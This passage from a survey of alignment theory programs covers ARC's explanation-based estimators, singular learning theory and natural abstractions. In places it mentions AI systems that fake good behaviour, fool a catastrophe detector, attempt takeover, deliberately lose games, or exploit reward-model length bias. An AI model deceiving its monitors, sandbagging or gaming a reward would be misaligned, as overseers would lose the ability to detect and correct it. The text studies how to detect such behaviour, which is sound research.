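The most detailed criticism of the program comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming sceptical. ARC publicised the criticism on its blog. Matolcsi recalled that colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, while he put it at about zero.

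Matolcsi doubted the no-coincidence principle even within mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect such grids to exist for every size divisible by four, but Matolcsi and colleagues could find no simple argument for this conjecture. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

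Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network learns from its data. A language model that sees "Barack" predicts "Obama", and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can include brute facts, one of them might be that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and then the explanation would not help detect a model that only pretends to behave well.

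In 2026 Christiano answered that the explanation should start from the simplest facts possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up very few of a model's weights. The fact that a particular model always behaves well is far more complicated, about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for the simplest set of facts wouldn't start from it. Christiano now wants ARC to explain everything inside a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data from outside. In chess, for example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen hurts a given player's chances more accurately than playing out many games would.

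This clarifies the problem but doesn't solve it. Every model worth worrying about has learned from real data. Another ARC researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the issue, and thought ARC should work on it alongside the purely computational case, but ARC has so far done little about it.

Matolcsi also asked how to decide when a search for explanations should stop. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached the part of the model that produced plans to deceive people. While Matolcsi was at ARC, it hoped to design a measure of explanation quality that would direct the search to the important parts first, but had no good idea how to do it.

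Christiano says that ARC no longer needs such a measure. It now looks for one explanation of the whole network, with about as many parameters as the network itself, and builds it up during training. ARC leaves details with no structure behind them to the estimator's calculations, which get more precise the longer the estimator runs. Christiano acknowledges that the new plan looks much more ambitious than the old one. But it has made failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer blame a bad estimate on a brute fact.

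Winer thinks ARC has to build the explanation during training, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works from the finished code. A trained network could in principle be scrambled in the same way. But this is difficult in practice because, as Matolcsi pointed out, companies often continue training a model they built earlier, and ARC might have to ask them to start again. ARC hopes that finding the explanation would cost no more than training, which would roughly double the total cost.

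### Whether alignment is in the computation at all

A different objection would apply even if ARC could explain every network perfectly. When Christiano announced the return to ARC, one reader replied that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it works for, what they want and what happens as a result, rather than a property of the model. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one office and negligent in another, and the difference may depend on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model. People can't learn which of these facts matter from an explanation of the model's computation.

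In ARC's simplest scheme, developers would first build a catastrophe detector separate from the estimator, perhaps from several existing models that investigate each output at length. The estimator would then calculate how often the detector would go off. ARC concedes that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. Winer calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

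In replies to other readers, Christiano described what ARC hopes to achieve without defining alignment. The estimator has no concept of trying, so it would never report that a chess program isn't trying to win. But if the program had some hidden reason to lose certain games, a good explanation would include the cause, and the estimated chance of winning those games would drop. Similarly, developers could estimate the probability that a thorough investigation of what a model is doing would find something terrible. That probability should rise sharply when the model begins an attempt to take over.

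This would fail if the model could take over in a way that no investigation would discover. To deal with that, ARC would need to refer to the hidden causes of what investigators see, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault when the camera shows it there. Christiano has some ideas for doing this but describes them as far from complete.

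## Singular learning theory and the study of how networks develop

ARC wants to explain everything a network does, while Timaeus began with something easier to measure, how far a network's weights can move before its performance gets worse. Singular learning theory (SLT) connects this freedom to move with the complexity of what the network has learned, and predicts when the network should switch from a simple solution to a more complex one during training. Timaeus's researchers have used measurements based on the theory to study networks with billions of weights and, in 2026, to retrain one. They have not yet shown that the theory explains why the measurements work.

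### Why classical statistics fails for networks

Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every setting of a model's weights. As data come in, probability shifts toward the settings that predict the data well, and the updated probabilities form the posterior. Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which every setting makes different predictions and any small change to the best setting makes the fit worse. With enough data, the posterior of a regular model becomes a narrow bell curve around the best setting, and half the number of weights is a sensible measure of the model's complexity.

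Neural networks break these rules. For example, a tiny network with two weights might turn an input x into w₁w₂x. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) both multiply the input by 6, so they can't be distinguished with any amount of data. If the right answer is always 0, at least one weight must be 0, and the other can have any value. The best settings then form a cross, which no bell curve fits. Larger networks have many versions of the same problem. For example, doubling all the weights into a relu neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

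Statisticians call such models singular. Watanabe analysed them with algebraic geometry, which studies shapes like the cross. The theory's main quantity, the learning coefficient, describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to a single trained network.

If the loss is a landscape, the trained weights are a point at the bottom of a valley. Nearby settings of the weights with a loss within ε of the bottom occupy some volume. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Each time ε halves, specifying a good enough setting takes about λ more bits. A low λ therefore means that good settings are plentiful and easy to specify.

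If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1, half the number of weights, as in any regular model.

For the network that computes w₁w₂x, the mean squared error is w₁²w₂² if the right answer is 0 and the average of x² is 1. The settings with a loss below ε form a cross with thin arms along both axes. Within the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), where log is the natural logarithm. Apart from the logarithmic factor, the area scales as √ε, so λ is 1/2. With ε at 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008 per cent of the square and the cross about 5.6 per cent, although both models have two weights.

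### The free-energy formula

Watanabe's formula shows how much posterior probability a valley receives:

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

Here F is the free energy, n is the number of training examples, and L is the average loss per example at the bottom of the valley. The valley with the lowest F has the most posterior probability. The loss must be the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, which is the usual loss for language models. The multiplicity m, which is 1 for the disc and 2 for the cross, accounts for extra logarithms like the one in the area of the cross. The bounded terms include the effect of the probabilities the learner started with.

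The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalises complexity and grows only with log n. A learner with little data should therefore prefer a simple solution that fits fairly well, and switch to a more complex and accurate one as data accumulate.

Suppose that solution A has a loss of 0.100 and λ of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.095 and λ of 30. Leaving out the smaller terms gives these values:

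| Training examples | F for A | F for B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,226 | A |
| 42,600 | 4,367 | 4,367 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,845 | B |

The two are equal when n/log n is (30 − 10)/(0.100 − 0.095), or 4,000, which happens at about 42,600 examples. The change is sudden because probability depends exponentially on F. At 41,000 examples the posterior odds are about 1,700 to 1 for A, and at 44,000 they are about 470 to 1 for B. In SLT, this sudden change is called a phase transition. The smaller terms could shift the transition, and when n is small they could remove it.

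### Measuring the local learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it in four steps.

1. Start from the trained weights w* and record their loss.
2. Let the weights wander by taking many noisy gradient steps. Each step changes w by −(s/2) × [(n/log n)∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] plus random noise with variance s, where s is the step size. The gradient pushes the weights towards low loss, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w*.
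3. Average the loss over the places the weights visit, and subtract the loss at w*.
4. Multiply the difference by n/log n.

With a million training examples, n/log n is about 72,400, so if wandering raises the average loss by 0.001, the estimated LLC is about 72. For the disc, the average rise is log n/n if the pull is weak, and multiplying it by n/log n gives exactly 1, which is the right answer. In a flatter valley, wandering raises the loss less, so the estimate is lower.

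Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no ReLU or similar operation between them. These are the most realistic networks for which mathematicians know the true coefficients, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each improved accuracy on new images and lowered the LLC, even when the networks had all reached zero training loss.

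The formula assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, but researchers usually apply it in the middle of training. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that there is no clear way to check this assumption. They were more confident about which parts of a network had higher LLCs than about the estimated values.

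There is also no proof that the wandering weights explore the valley properly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that tuning the sampler can take a lot of computation when the right answer is unknown. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on deep linear networks and found that they recovered real information about the valley despite the missing guarantees. The best sampler adjusted its step size separately for each weight.

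Results on linear networks may not carry over to language models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the sampler on Pythia-1B, a public language model with a billion weights. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling around the solution that training had found. When they strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only that pull.

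### Stages of development

Developmental interpretability depends on phase transitions, or something like them, happening in real training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) provided early evidence from tiny networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. During training, these networks jumped between ways of encoding the input. The jumps lowered the loss and raised the LLC, as the formula predicts when a learner moves away from a simple solution.

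*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) then looked for stages in the training of two small transformers. It estimated the LLC throughout training, divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, and checked whether each stage matched a change in what the networks could do.

One network, a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer common phrases. Over the next two stages it built an induction circuit, which continues a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In the fifth stage it converged. The other network, with about 50,000 weights, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It began by giving the best answer possible without using the examples, then learned to use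 them, and finally specialised in the kinds of input it saw in training.

Most of the stages matched a recognisable change, and similar stages appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting weights. In the smaller network, standard measures of curvature did not reveal the boundaries between stages. These results are encouraging, but a network in training is always learning something, so researchers who track enough abilities will probably find one that changes in any given period.

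Timaeus originally expected sharp transitions. In early 2024 it reported that the transitions it had found were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, and it began calling them developmental stages. The new term fits the evidence better but makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence by separately measuring the 3-million-weight model's attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. For each measurement, they let only one head's weights vary and held the rest of the model fixed. Heads that did the same job had LLC curves of similar shapes. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, ended with lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many phrases.

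Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had partly specialised in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions suffered most. For this head, those predictions involved more punctuation and special characters, which supported the idea. The LLC measurements also led them to a previously unknown circuit, later supported by other methods, in which heads in different layers work together to predict phrases.

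Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied networks that learn a general method and later replace it with one that works only for the tasks in their training data. Their LLC measurements supported the explanation that networks switch methods because the balance between loss and complexity changes during training.

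### Simple policies with the wrong goal

This balance could matter for safety if a simple solution pursues the wrong goal. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The paper replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn, and replaced training examples with attempts at the task. Its theorem assumes that no attempt can earn more than the best policy would earn on average from the same starting position. That is true when actions have fixed results, but often false when chance plays a part.

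They tested the prediction by training a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and could otherwise be anywhere. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, eating the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 training runs, the average LLC in these three phases was 28, 126 and 329, and regret fell at each change. Elliott and colleagues chose settings for these runs that made both changes as common as possible. With some other settings, the network skipped the middle phase.

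If training had stopped in the middle phase, the mouse would have seemed fairly competent because it often reached the cheese, but it would have been heading for the corner. The formula explains why a learner might stay in such a phase. If solution A in the earlier example pursued the wrong goal and B the right one, Bayesian learning would give A more probability until it had seen about 42,600 examples. Elliott and colleagues suggest that models that learn to judge answers by their length, and agents that learn to gather resources whatever their task, may be examples of the same effect.

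### Changing the training data

A developer who expected a network to settle on the wrong solution would want to know which training examples to add or remove. Susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (2025) applied to small language models, are meant to identify such examples without retraining the network for each one.

The sampler that estimates the LLC produces many slightly altered copies of the network. Researchers record each copy's loss on one training example and another property they care about. If the copies that do unusually well on the example also have more of the property, giving the example more weight in training should increase the property. The susceptibility is −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), where φ is the property, ℓ is the loss on the example, L is the average loss and Cov is the covariance across the copies.

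*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a similar covariance to find the training examples that most affected a model's behaviour. The classical method inverts the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a singular model the loss is completely flat in some directions, so inverting the matrix means dividing by zero. The newer method avoids the inversion and can handle models with billions of weights. In tests it matched the best classical methods. Timaeus reports that outside researchers have used it to detect backdoors.

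Measuring susceptibilities in larger models takes a lot of computation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) sorts text into clusters by its susceptibilities, and its measurements on a model with 1.4 billion weights took up to five days on 40 high-end processors. About half the clusters in the smallest model, with 14 million weights, matched features that a different interpretability method had found in a larger model.

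Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reversed the calculation. They began with a change they wanted in the network and worked out the smallest adjustment to the training data that should produce it. In the 3-million-parameter language model, they gave more or less weight in training to the words most closely connected with the induction circuit. Setting that weight to zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Quadrupling it made the circuit form sooner, often with three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

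In their second, harder experiment, Wang and Murfet trained networks to recognise correctly nested brackets. The training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could get a perfect score either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. They added sequences that they expected to make checking the nesting a more complex solution, and all 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count.

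Wang and Murfet also tried to push networks the other way, towards nesting, by changing the data to make counting more complex. The networks' average accuracy on the omitted sequences rose from 31 to 50 per cent, so more of them were checking the nesting. But they had meant to raise the LLC of counting, and the new data lowered the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting. They suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method that assumes small changes.

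### Retraining a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a practical problem with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers in RLHF. Reward models tend to give too much credit to long and heavily formatted answers, and the language models learn to exploit this.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a public Google model with 9 billion parameters, as a reward model on about 75,000 pairs of answers. They measured its bias with a benchmark called RM-Bench. In the easy questions the better answer is also longer or more elaborately formatted, in the normal questions the styles match, and in the hard questions the worse answer has the more elaborate style. They calculated a weight for each training pair that should make the model worse on easy questions and better on hard ones, then used these weights to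 train the model again from the beginning. About 5 per cent of pairs got a negative weight, and in those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

They did this once with three targets, one for each level of difficulty, and once with fifteen, one for each level within each of five kinds of question. The figures are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five training runs.

| Test | Original training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
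|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard questions fell from 45 percentage points to 17. Weighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse, so the method did more than favor short answers. The same pair weights also reduced the bias of Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and had a smaller effect on a Llama model from Meta.

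But Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure success. The score on RewardBench 2, whose questions were not used to calculate the weights, fell slightly. The improvement was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 30 to 66 per cent on hard questions about everyday conversation but stayed at 29 per cent on hard questions about code.

The one serious side effect appeared on RM-Bench questions that look dangerous but deserve an answer. Accuracy on the easy ones fell from 96 to 52 per cent, which is close to chance. The better answer is usually long and the worse one is a short refusal, so a model that has learned to penalize length may score the refusal higher. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small class of training pairs, confirmed this with a further experiment, and used the finding when they designed the fifteen targets.

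The side effect illustrates a limit of SLT that Resolution acknowledges: it might provide ways to adjust training without showing what to aim for. In this case, people could adjust the weights on the training pairs, but they still had to decide that length should affect reward models' scores less and find a benchmark that measured this. Their first choice of targets damaged something they hadn't meant to change. People can easily notice such a mistake when the goal is to reduce the effect of length. It would be much harder to write a benchmark for the honesty of a very capable system whose answers nobody can check.

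### Whether the theory explains the results

In 2023 Timaeus did not know whether SLT had any use in deep learning. By early 2024 it was much more confident that it did, although the largest networks it had measured accurately were still linear. By late 2026 its researchers had used quantities from SLT to find an unknown circuit, choose which algorithm a small network would learn and reduce a real bias in a model of practical size. These results are good evidence that the measurements are useful, but it is less certain that they work for the reasons SLT gives.

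The main gap is between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The free-energy formula describes a learner that considers every setting of the weights at once. Gradient descent has only one setting at a time and moves to others nearby, so training could fail to reach a valley even if it has nearly all the posterior probability. It is also unclear what n should be for a network that learns in steps. Elliott and colleagues used the number of attempts the network had made so far, but acknowledged that the exact relationship is an open problem. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two kinds of learning a hypothesis. They cite their own results as evidence for it, because changes chosen with Bayesian calculations had the predicted effects under gradient descent.

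Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran an outside test. They disabled or altered parts of Pythia-1B and identified 26 that help it match brackets, then checked whether they could find the same parts by measuring the loss landscape. At the end of training, ranking the model's 144 parts by LLC gave similar results to ranking them by the effect of disabling them, with a correlation of 0.64. On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16.

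Their results also cast doubt on whether SLT was needed. The theory's advantage over classical statistics lies in valleys that ordinary curvature describes badly. But as long as the sampled weights stayed where the model's predictions were unchanged, curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and for all but about 0.03 per cent of it in one test. The estimate also kept growing as they demanded a closer fit, instead of settling on a single value. The standard sampler's estimate did track the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was, even though the sampler moved much too far, while none of the more careful measurements did. The standard method may therefore be detecting something real about learning that isn't the LLC. Ji and colleagues studied one model on one artificial task, so other models could behave differently.

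In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse made the more basic objection that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they haven't seen. The theory shows that Bayesian learning prefers solutions with a low λ, but not that such solutions are likely to be true. Whether they are depends on how a network's design connects its weights to the functions it computes. Someone could design a network in which an enormous number of weight settings produced a bizarre function, giving it the lowest λ, and Bayesian learning would then favour that function.

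Later work partly addresses this objection. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that the LLC helps determine how briefly what a network has learned can be described, and short descriptions often generalise well. In the ResNet18 experiments, a lower LLC also went with better accuracy on new images. But neither result shows why the networks people use should have low LLCs for the right functions.

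Timaeus's applications do not need a full answer to Skalse's objection. Finding stages of training or reweighting data requires the LLC and susceptibilities to respond to changes inside the network, whether or not simple solutions are usually correct. In the mouse experiment the simpler policy was wrong, but a theory that lets researchers measure how strongly learning prefers that policy would still be valuable.

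### Contact with networks and the order of events

SLT has gone further than ARC's program in connecting its theory to neural networks. It reaches grade one because it predicts how loss and complexity should change during training, at least if gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. It clearly reaches grade two, with measurements on trained language models of up to several billion weights, although Ji and colleagues have made it less clear what some of those measurements mean. The retrained reward model is a first, limited example of grade three, since the method's inventors did the retraining themselves and no AI company is known to have adopted the method.

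The measurements also came earlier relative to the funding than at ARC. Before SFF's first grant in late 2023, researchers had tested the LLC on linear networks and found jumps in tiny networks. By the time Open Philanthropy made its grants in January 2025, they had studied stages and attention heads in a small language model, and Timaeus was reporting that it could estimate the LLC for models with billions of weights. *Patterning in Practice* came out after Resolution launched, though Coefficient Giving may have known about the work beforehand. One would expect this order if funders were responding to work on real networks.

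At least one supporter, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, had other reasons. Gleave, an informal adviser to Timaeus, explained them in a public comment on its 2024 appeal for money. Gleave did not understand SLT well enough to judge its chances and was somewhat sceptical of such theories, having seen other elegant approximations of neural networks explain little in practice, but was impressed by how well the team worked and how much it produced. If SLT turned out to be a dead end, Gleave expected Timaeus to notice and move on to something better.

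## Natural abstractions and how far they have been tested on networks

Timaeus can measure when part of a network forms, but those measurements don't reveal what in the world that part represents. Wentworth and Lorell want a theory that would explain this using the concepts that people and networks share. In 2025 they published a theorem about when one learner's concepts translate into another's. Their one serious attempt to apply the theory to a trained network failed. The best evidence that networks share concepts comes from researchers outside the program.

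### Three claims in one hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that the world can be summarized briefly in ways that still allow good predictions. For example, an engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only the voltages, or ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logical circuit, and still predict what the computer will do. The second claim is that people's everyday concepts, such as trees and cars, are mostly summaries of this kind. The third is that many other learners, including trained networks, will find the same summaries.

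Hardly anyone disputes the claim about the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) support the claim about people by pointing out that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. Babies would need vastly more if they had to consider every possible way of grouping things, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. But people don't share all their concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. The island sometimes didn't exist, but some Western anthropologists thought it was an emergency port.

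If networks share people's concepts, alignment becomes easier. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth proposed that developers look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and then "Retarget the Search", which means making the AI's planning process pursue that goal instead of its old one. This would be dangerous if the concept only seemed to be the right one. For example, part of a network might respond to every test photograph of a healthy person but track whether people look healthy on camera, not whether they are healthy. With a good enough theory, developers could trust that the network's concept matched the human one even in situations they hadn't tested.

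Wentworth once estimated at least an 85 per cent chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure about human values themselves. An AI could share people's concept of a child without sharing their concept of a child's best interests. One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so they may not be natural for an AI.

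### Natural latents

A latent is a hidden variable that a learner uses to explain its observations. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes two drawings. One artist draws random green and purple lines, then gives a second artist a copy with only the green ones. The second artist adds new purple lines at random. Someone predicting the second drawing from the first needs to remember only the green lines.

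The green lines are a natural latent because they meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given the latent. For someone who already knows the green lines, the rest of one drawing is no help in predicting the other.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines the latent. Anyone can read the green lines off either drawing.

Real cases rarely fit exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, the mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information each part gives about the other when Λ is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part.

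Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, each equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 100. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Each batch also reveals the bias almost perfectly. Guessing 0.7 when most flips are heads and 0.3 when most are tails is wrong for about one batch in 110,000, and an exact tie, which gives no information, occurs in about one in 77,000. The redundancy error is about 0.00006 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen no flips.

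| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | 0 | 0.00006 |
| The first flip | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The bias and the first flip | 0 | 0.88 |
| Every flip in the first batch | 0 | 88 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

The first flip fails redundancy because the second batch doesn't determine it. Someone who has seen only the second batch knows the bias but can predict the first flip with only 70 per cent confidence, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The first flip also fails mediation, because it is weak evidence about the bias, which is what connects the two batches.

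The errors depend on how one divides the world into parts. For the same coin, if the parts were single flips instead of batches of 100, each part would indicate the wrong bias 30 per cent of the time, and the redundancy error would be 0.88 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large parts because their bound on the error gets worse as the number of parts grows. They would split 1,000 die rolls into two batches of 500.

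Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each part determines the value of some shared quantity, and the parts are independent given that value. Temperature comes close to this in a gas, since it can be estimated from any small region, and regions far enough apart are nearly independent once it is known.

### When concepts translate

Two learners can make identical predictions and still use different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two such learners, Alice and Bob, and ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. They assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe, agree on how to divide those observations into X₁ and X₂, and each have a latent that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain of this if and only if her latent is natural.

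The proof is short. If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ alone determines it, and so does X₂ alone. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the values of Alice's latent computed from each are independent too. But these values always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore can't vary once Bob's is fixed, so Bob's determines it.

For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ alone must determine her latent. Bob could equally use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

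When the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, its conclusion still holds approximately. The uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error. In the coin example, any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation exactly must determine the bias to within about 0.00013 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Two batches of 1,000 flips nearly always have the same median, heads or tails, unless the coin is close to fair. The redundancy error for the median is 0.058 bits, so the bias must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits. Two batches can share a coarse summary like the median more reliably than a precise one, since no finite batch reveals the exact bias.

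The theorem's assumptions are hard for an AI and its developers to meet. A very capable AI would predict many things better than people do, so their predictions would agree for only some observations. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that either of them has a natural latent, or that anyone can find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

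### The 2023 critique

Much of this mathematics came after a long critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner in 2023. They thought abstraction was important for alignment but found that the theory lacked key definitions and proofs and had hardly any experimental support. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a newcomer's guide to the program, still recommends their survey of related work.

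One of Chan, Lang and Jenner's objections concerned the telephone theorem, an early result about information passed along an endless chain. Each step can lose information about the starting point but can't add any, so the amount eventually settles, and whatever survives must pass from step to step almost perfectly. They argued that most useful concepts matter only at moderate distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy.

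Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that finite distances were harder to handle than expected. The natural latents theorem largely answers this objection because it states its approximation errors explicitly. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth called approximation the biggest problem with the earlier mathematics and considered it basically solved. The 2025 paper also includes full proofs, whereas Chan, Lang and Jenner had to write out a formal proof of the telephone theorem themselves. Wentworth had also announced a proof that natural abstractions lead to a mathematically convenient family of probability distributions, but told the critics that the proof was wrong and the claim itself was probably false.

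The objection about how to divide up the world has not been resolved. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side both are on, so the positions share redundant information. But someone could instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, and these two numbers may share no information. Wentworth replied that physics favours variables that each describe a single place. The critics were doubtful, since physicists often use midpoints and distances. The 2025 theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on the division.

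The theory also ignores how hard information is to use. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Two networks could similarly contain the same latent in forms that nobody can match up. Wentworth's 2025 update lists this among the next problems to solve, because natural latents specify what information a learner needs much more fully than how to represent it.

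There may also be far too many natural latents. Robert Adragna, who studied the hypothesis on Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship, asked which ones a capable AI would learn. A collection of dogs shares whatever makes them dogs, but every smaller group within it also has things in common, and 20 dogs form more than a million groups. The theorem doesn't predict which of these a network would represent.

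Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth considered the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim and had three times in 2021 been optimistic about testing it soon, but no major test had followed by 2023. Wentworth answered that the aim was to find the right ideas quickly, and that it was hardest to know what an experiment was measuring when it concerned the unsettled details. The critics accepted that priority but thought more precision would help with it.

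### The program's own tests

Wentworth had already tried some of the ideas on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. In one test on a classifier, a handful of badly classified images dominated the results. A test on image generators went better. When two separately trained generators produced nearly the same image, small internal changes could alter it in roughly the same ways in both. Distant parts of an image also shared a dependence on a few internal variables and little else, much as the theory suggests. Wentworth called this rough testing and did not carefully derive the predictions from the theory.

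The largest test began in late 2023, after natural latents had made the theory easier to apply. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor around a standard image-generating network. They planned to find natural latents inside the network and let users adjust them. If these latents matched human concepts, adjusting one should produce a natural edit, such as moving one person's head without changing the rest of the picture.

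They took the quickest approach at every step, hoping to succeed or to learn why they hadn't. The editor "did not work very well", and they learned little from the failure. By the end of 2024 they considered the project a major mistake. Wentworth thought it had gone about as well as the earlier test on digits, which had aimed to move anything at all in a natural way.

This result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The editor could have failed because the network had no suitable latents, because the method couldn't find them, or because Wentworth and Lorell took too many shortcuts. The experiment would have been more useful if they had first measured mediation and redundancy for some variable inside the network, so that they could tell these explanations apart.

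They then spent several weeks applying the theory to fluids. Engineers who simulate fluids have to choose by hand which large-scale quantities to track, and a good theory of abstraction might automate that choice. The work had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024, when they were starting another project with an image generator.

Wentworth prefers image networks to language models because pixels have a simpler relation to physical objects than words do. For example, a statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" reveals little about where real dogs are relative to real people. Several readers disagreed, arguing that text is much cleaner than pixels and closer to the concepts people use. They disagreed partly because their goals differed, since Wentworth wants to use networks to learn about patterns in the world, whereas most interpretability researchers want to understand the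 network.

In 2025 the program's focus moved from natural latents to finding the next piece of theory. Wentworth describes two ways forward. One is to start from physical systems, as in the gas example. The other is to train different networks on images or video, study how each represents what it has learned, and look for rules they have in common. Wentworth calls the work on networks "wide open" and expects it to need singular learning theory or something like it.

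### What other researchers have found in networks

Wentworth and Lorell rely on other people's experiments for their claim that networks share concepts. They cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. More recent measurements support a weaker version of the hypothesis.

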